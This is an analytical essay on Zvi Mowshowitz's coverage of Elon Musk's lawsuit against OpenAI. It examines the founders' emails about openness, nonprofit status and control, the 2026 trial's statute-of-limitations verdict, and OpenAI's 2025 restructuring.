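Mowshowitz thought the mistake reflected badly on OpenAI, which would one day have to handle "cybersecurity and intelligence and game theory issues around superintelligent AI". Attackers use whatever information a defender forgets to hide. Somebody at OpenAI had apparently checked that the words were unreadable but hadn't considered what the bars revealed. A fixed label such as "[name removed]" would have prevented this.

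It is still only a small piece of evidence. If Bland was right, the software was partly at fault, and lawyers or communications staff may have prepared the documents. The secret was also minor, since most readers who knew the field could have guessed it. The mistake shows that OpenAI did not review this post carefully, but it shows little about how well its security staff protected its models.

### What he passed over

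Mowshowitz reproduced OpenAI's claim that Musk had wanted control of the company, but did not comment on it. Without documents to support it, he may have been wise not to take sides. But OpenAI's leaders had also said that it was against the mission for any one person to have absolute control. Readers could reasonably have asked whether this applied to Altman, who had returned within days after the board dismissed him.

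More surprisingly, he left out the hard takeoff. Sutskever's full email makes a safety argument close to Mowshowitz's own case against open models. If he had quoted it, his readers would have seen that OpenAI's chief scientist once had a better reason for being less open than the one OpenAI chose to print. They could also have asked whether that reason explained the secrecy around GPT-4.

Mowshowitz's largest omission was the nonprofit's duties. He discussed none of the four grounds Musk had pleaded besides breach of contract. Brakman Reiser, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, thought that OpenAI's leaders might have crossed the line in commercialising its technology, but that Musk was "surely the wrong person" to sue over it. Money given to a charity no longer belongs to the donors, and they usually cannot sue over how the charity spends it. In most cases only the charity's directors and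 the state attorney general can. Without this rule, rivals and disgruntled supporters could wear charities down with lawsuits.

She worried that this left nobody to enforce the duties. OpenAI's directors were unlikely to sue themselves, and attorneys general have few resources. An attorney general who took on OpenAI could expect high costs and a fight with several technology billionaires. Hall was more hopeful about Musk's chances. He argued that most commentators had overlooked the law on charitable trusts and donors' intentions because lawyers outside the nonprofit field rarely deal with it.

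A charity has to serve its stated purpose even if it has signed no contract and promised its donors nothing. Mowshowitz's two reasons for calling the lawsuit silly therefore do not address its most serious accusation. The jury did not decide that accusation in 2026 either, because it found that Musk had sued too late (Murray and Andhov, 2026, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*).

*AI #55* has no entry on the lawsuit in its table of contents, but in it Mowshowitz returned to one of the examples in OpenAI's post. To show that it was spreading the benefits of AI, OpenAI had written that Albania was using its tools to join the European Union up to five and a half years sooner. The work involved translating thousands of pages of EU law and incorporating them into Albanian law. Mowshowitz thought GPT-4 was a sensible aid for this, but that letting it do the whole job without experts checking the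 results would be "utter madness".

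## What later emails and the 2026 trial added

Musk withdrew his February 2024 complaint on 11 June, a day before a judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so no court ruled on it. On 5 August he sued again, this time in federal court in northern California. His accusations were much broader, and Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* lists the case under racketeering. In November he added Microsoft as a defendant and asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company before the trial.

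Musk's lawyers filed many of the founders' old emails with the court that autumn. OpenAI published more on 13 December 2024. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (January 2026) added notes of a 2017 phone call and pages from Brockman's private journal. Musk's side had obtained the journal through the lawsuit and quoted it first.

### From contract to charitable trust

Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on 4 March 2025 but offered an early trial, which Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff accepted. In Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, Toberoff did not mention a contract but said he looked forward to a jury confirming that Altman had taken charitable contributions knowing they were for the public's benefit.

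Musk could not show a contract with definite terms, but a charitable trust needs only a donor who gives property for a particular charitable purpose and a recipient who accepts it for that purpose. If the recipient then uses it for something else, a court can intervene. The trust claim also offered Musk a way around the rule that donors usually cannot sue over a charity's spending, because he said he had given his money on specific terms. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his terms were not specific enough to create a trust.

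In May 2025 the judge dismissed claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty but let claims of fraud and unjust enrichment continue. In January 2026, Law360 reported, she refused to decide the case for OpenAI without a trial but cut some of the claims against Microsoft.

Three claims reached the jury, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and of unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit. He accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. None of these claims depended on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

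Musk told the jury on 28 April that the case was very simple and that "it's not OK to steal a charity," The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. His lead trial lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos.

### Openness

Eleven weeks after the "Yup", Brockman asked Musk to approve a fuller account of what "Open" meant. On 21 March 2016 he sent Musk two draft answers for a *Wired* fact-checker who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. Brockman wrote that doing so was the best approach in the short term, but that OpenAI might later choose to hold back "a potentially dangerous technology" for a while. Either way, he wrote, OpenAI would give away the benefits of its research. Musk answered "Sounds good" six hours later.

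This is stronger evidence against Musk than the "Yup", because Brockman had sent him a statement meant for the public and asked whether it matched what Musk would say himself. It also weakens the suspicion that OpenAI kept the narrower meaning private, since Brockman was ready to share that meaning with a journalist within months of the launch.

The founders had discussed exceptions to openness before the launch. On 20 November 2015 Altman told Musk that under the bylaws, OpenAI would need the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Musk objected to other parts of that email but not to this one. In April 2018 Altman sent him a draft of the charter, in which OpenAI said it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. Musk replied "Sounds fine" within an hour, though by then he had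 left the board.

One document that favours Musk is his own draft of the launch announcement. In it he wrote that OpenAI's philosophy was to "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible", and Altman kept nearly the same words in his revision. Both versions refer to the technology itself, not only its benefits. But the phrase could also cover selling wide access to a model, which is how Kwon defended OpenAI's business in 2024.

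The founders gave danger as their reason for withholding research in the *Wired* answers, the bylaws and the charter, as Sutskever had in his email. So the emails make it very hard to argue that OpenAI promised to publish everything, but they do not explain why the company kept GPT-4's design secret.

The trial did little to settle that. The exchange that ended in "Yup" was an exhibit, but Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped both sides from arguing at length about AI safety. Law360 reported that when jurors asked about it, she did not let the lawyers respond.

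### A nonprofit or a company

Musk had doubts about a pure nonprofit from the start. Altman had planned to pay researchers partly in Y Combinator stock, and Musk thought this would muddy their incentives. In reply to Altman's email of 20 November 2015, he wrote that the structure did not seem optimal and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", a C corp being an ordinary company with shareholders. Yet less than three weeks later, he drafted an announcement that called OpenAI a nonprofit with no obligation to generate financial returns.

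At the trial, Musk's lawyers used other messages from 2015 to argue that he had given money on condition that OpenAI stayed a charity. Altman had asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that they had to discuss governance first, because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman described his plan for a "pure play" nonprofit. These messages support a charitable trust better than anything in the March emails because Musk raised the purpose before paying, although he asked for a discussion and did not state a condition.

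Musk also disliked the partnership with Microsoft from early on. In September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million, on terms that included promoting Microsoft's products. Musk wrote that this made him feel nauseous. He accepted a revised offer that dropped the promotion requirement, on condition that Microsoft did not use the deal in active messaging.

By mid-2017 the founders needed far more computing power, and all of them were considering a for-profit company. Brockman met Musk on 13 July and told Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, that Musk had said a nonprofit was "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 21 July Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans as "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman answered that OpenAI should become a for-profit research and hardware company in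 2018 and later a government project. On 11 August, when OpenAI's system beat top human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, Musk called the win "the triggering event" for the next step.

According to notes of a call that September, Musk discussed moving from a nonprofit to "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp". The founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Musk added that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form". His lawyers later told the court that he had insisted OpenAI remain essentially a philanthropic endeavour, but left out that he was describing a for-profit company. That omission was more serious than the one OpenAI had made in Sutskever's email. On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial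 Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

These records show that Musk wanted a for-profit company, which OpenAI had only asserted in March 2024. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that he admitted at the trial that he had supported one. He testified that he objected to Altman and Brockman letting the for-profit arm overshadow the charity and enrich the two of them.

The talks collapsed on 20 September 2017. Musk told the others, "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would stop funding them until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he would be "a fool" paying for their start-up. Altman replied the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" A day later, Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever also wanted to continue with it.

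This is Musk's best evidence that he received an assurance, because he had tied further money to OpenAI remaining a nonprofit and the others seemed to agree. But he had been negotiating for a company of his own only days earlier, and OpenAI says his direct donations stopped in 2017, so little of his money can have followed the assurance.

Brockman's journal shows that the agreement was short-lived. On 6 November, less than seven weeks after Altman's reply, he wrote that he and Sutskever had concluded "we truly want the b-corp". His notes from the same day record Altman telling them that if they would not be happy with the nonprofit, they should work out how to do it. Brockman worried about telling Musk that they were committed, writing that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also predicted Musk's complaint: "his story will correctly be that we weren't honest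 with him in the end".

OpenAI argued that Musk's lawyers had taken these lines out of context. It said Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to quit for a time. According to OpenAI, they considered this but never accepted, so they never lied to him. The full notes partly support this account, because they show Brockman arguing against making a promise he might break. But even in context, he also thought Musk would be right to call them dishonest.

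Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) described Molo pressing Brockman at the trial on another line from the journal, about it being "morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI without Musk. The line is less useful to Musk than it sounds, because Brockman was worried about wronging Musk, his partner. He thought it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him". Musk's legal claim was about a wrong to the charity, which on that view would have happened whether or not he was part of the conversion.

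The journal also gives Musk's side of the billion-dollar commitment. In Brockman's notes of their conversation, Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash and that people named on OpenAI's website had not contributed. He doubted anyone would donate the $10 billion OpenAI said it would eventually need.

In January 2018 the founders considered raising money through an initial coin offering, a public sale of a new cryptocurrency. Musk rejected the idea on 31 January because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. Brockman answered that OpenAI's "moral high ground" was its biggest tool and that they should do their best to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI announced the capped-profit company 14 months later.

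### Who would control it

A document that emerged later also supported OpenAI's claim that Musk had wanted majority equity. On 4 September 2017 Brockman told Zilis that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50% and 60%.

Musk set out his plan for the board on 13 September. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have three seats. Investors in the first funding round, in which Musk would hold most of the shares, would appoint four. "I would unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly," he wrote. He expected the board to grow to 12 members, or to 16 if it was "deciding the fate of the world".

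| Board size | Share held by Musk's four seats | Votes for a majority | Extra votes Musk would need | Votes to add a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 12 | 33% | 7 | 3 | 11 |
| 16 | 25% | 9 | 5 | 15 |

Musk would appoint four directors, who could outvote the others on a board of seven but not on a board of nine or more, so he was right that growth would end his control. But he also proposed that nobody could join or leave unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two directors could therefore keep the board at seven, so his control would change quickly only if he let it. Altman and his colleagues could also have blocked new members, but they had no reason to preserve Musk's majority.

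Sutskever and Brockman raised the problem a week later in an email to Musk and Altman titled "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want this, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They wrote that OpenAI existed partly to stop Hassabis from creating an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes after they sent the email.

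In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement because they did not understand his "cost function", a machine-learning term used here to mean what he really wanted. They did not know why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, and said that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also criticised themselves for letting the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions.

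OpenAI quoted only the criticism of Musk in the main text of its December 2024 post. Readers had to open the full email separately to see the passage about Altman. That passage is relevant to Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman in 2023 because he had put doubts about Altman in writing six years earlier. The email does not show that those doubts were justified, and Sutskever and Brockman also praised Altman in it for standing his ground against Musk on control.

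Some of OpenAI's claims are still supported only by its own account. It wrote that Musk had wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that when the founders discussed succession, he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. It published no messages in which he said either of these things.

At the trial, Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control and stopped the funding when they refused. Musk said they had denied him a fair share of the equity. His lawyers emphasized to the jury what the other founders had gained. Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Altman held more than $1.65 billion in companies that had signed large deals with OpenAI, including the chip-maker Cerebras, which the founders had considered buying in 2017.

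Two weeks into the trial, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that neither side had produced conclusive evidence. Gonzalez Rogers told the court that the trial depended on "who the jurors are going to believe".

### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided otherwise, but she accepted the finding and dismissed the claims from the bench. A witness for Musk was tracing $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations when the clerk announced that the jury had finished.

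Musk had three years to sue over a breach of charitable trust. He filed in federal court on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off was 5 August 2021. He argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the caps on profits. OpenAI answered that he had known about the for-profit company since 2019.

The emails support OpenAI on what Musk knew about its plans for a capped-profit company. In March 2018 Zilis told him that Altman was considering an investment with returns capped at 50 times the amount invested. A month later she mentioned a subsidiary. Altman sent Musk the draft announcement of the capped-profit company on 6 March 2019, and Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it. He did not write to Altman that OpenAI was "a bait and switch" until October 2022, after reading that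 it was worth $20 billion.

Musk had accepted in his first complaint that a capped-profit company could serve the mission, so he could reasonably argue that knowing about the company did not mean knowing about a breach, which came later. Gonzalez Rogers had twice left the question to a jury for that reason. But the jurors found that Musk knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026).

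The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the questions about lateness on the verdict form. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Microsoft had helped. Nor did they rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk had forfeited his claim by trying to hire away its staff for a rival. But they had to reject Musk's account of when his claim arose, which is a real finding against him. Musk therefore overstated his case when he called the result a "calendar technicality", and so did OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, when he called it "a substantive one" and said the jury had found that Musk's stories were not facts.

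The verdict was that Musk sued too late, so it does not clear OpenAI of betraying its purpose. It also does not bind the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were not parties to the case. California's attorney general had declined to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025. Both attorneys general instead negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring, which it completed that October. Murray and Andhov thought the trial showed how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a nonprofit to its rules.

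Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested this would be difficult. She told the court there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026), and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. OpenAI has since written that the court affirmed the verdict, but it did not name a ruling or a date.

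### Mowshowitz on the restructuring

Mowshowitz took the nonprofit's interests far more seriously once OpenAI began to restructure. Under the deal of October 2025, the nonprofit received 26% of a new public benefit corporation, Microsoft received 27%, and other investors and employees received the rest. The deal also removed the cap on investors' profits. Mowshowitz titled his post on it "OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History". He objected that the nonprofit had given up strong control and a claim to all profits above the caps in exchange for weaker control and about a quarter of the shares.

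That is close to Musk's complaint about stealing a charity, which Mowshowitz had not discussed in "Oh Elon". It does not contradict that post. His new objection was about who owned the profits and controlled the company, so he could still think that Musk had no contract and that OpenAI should keep its models closed.
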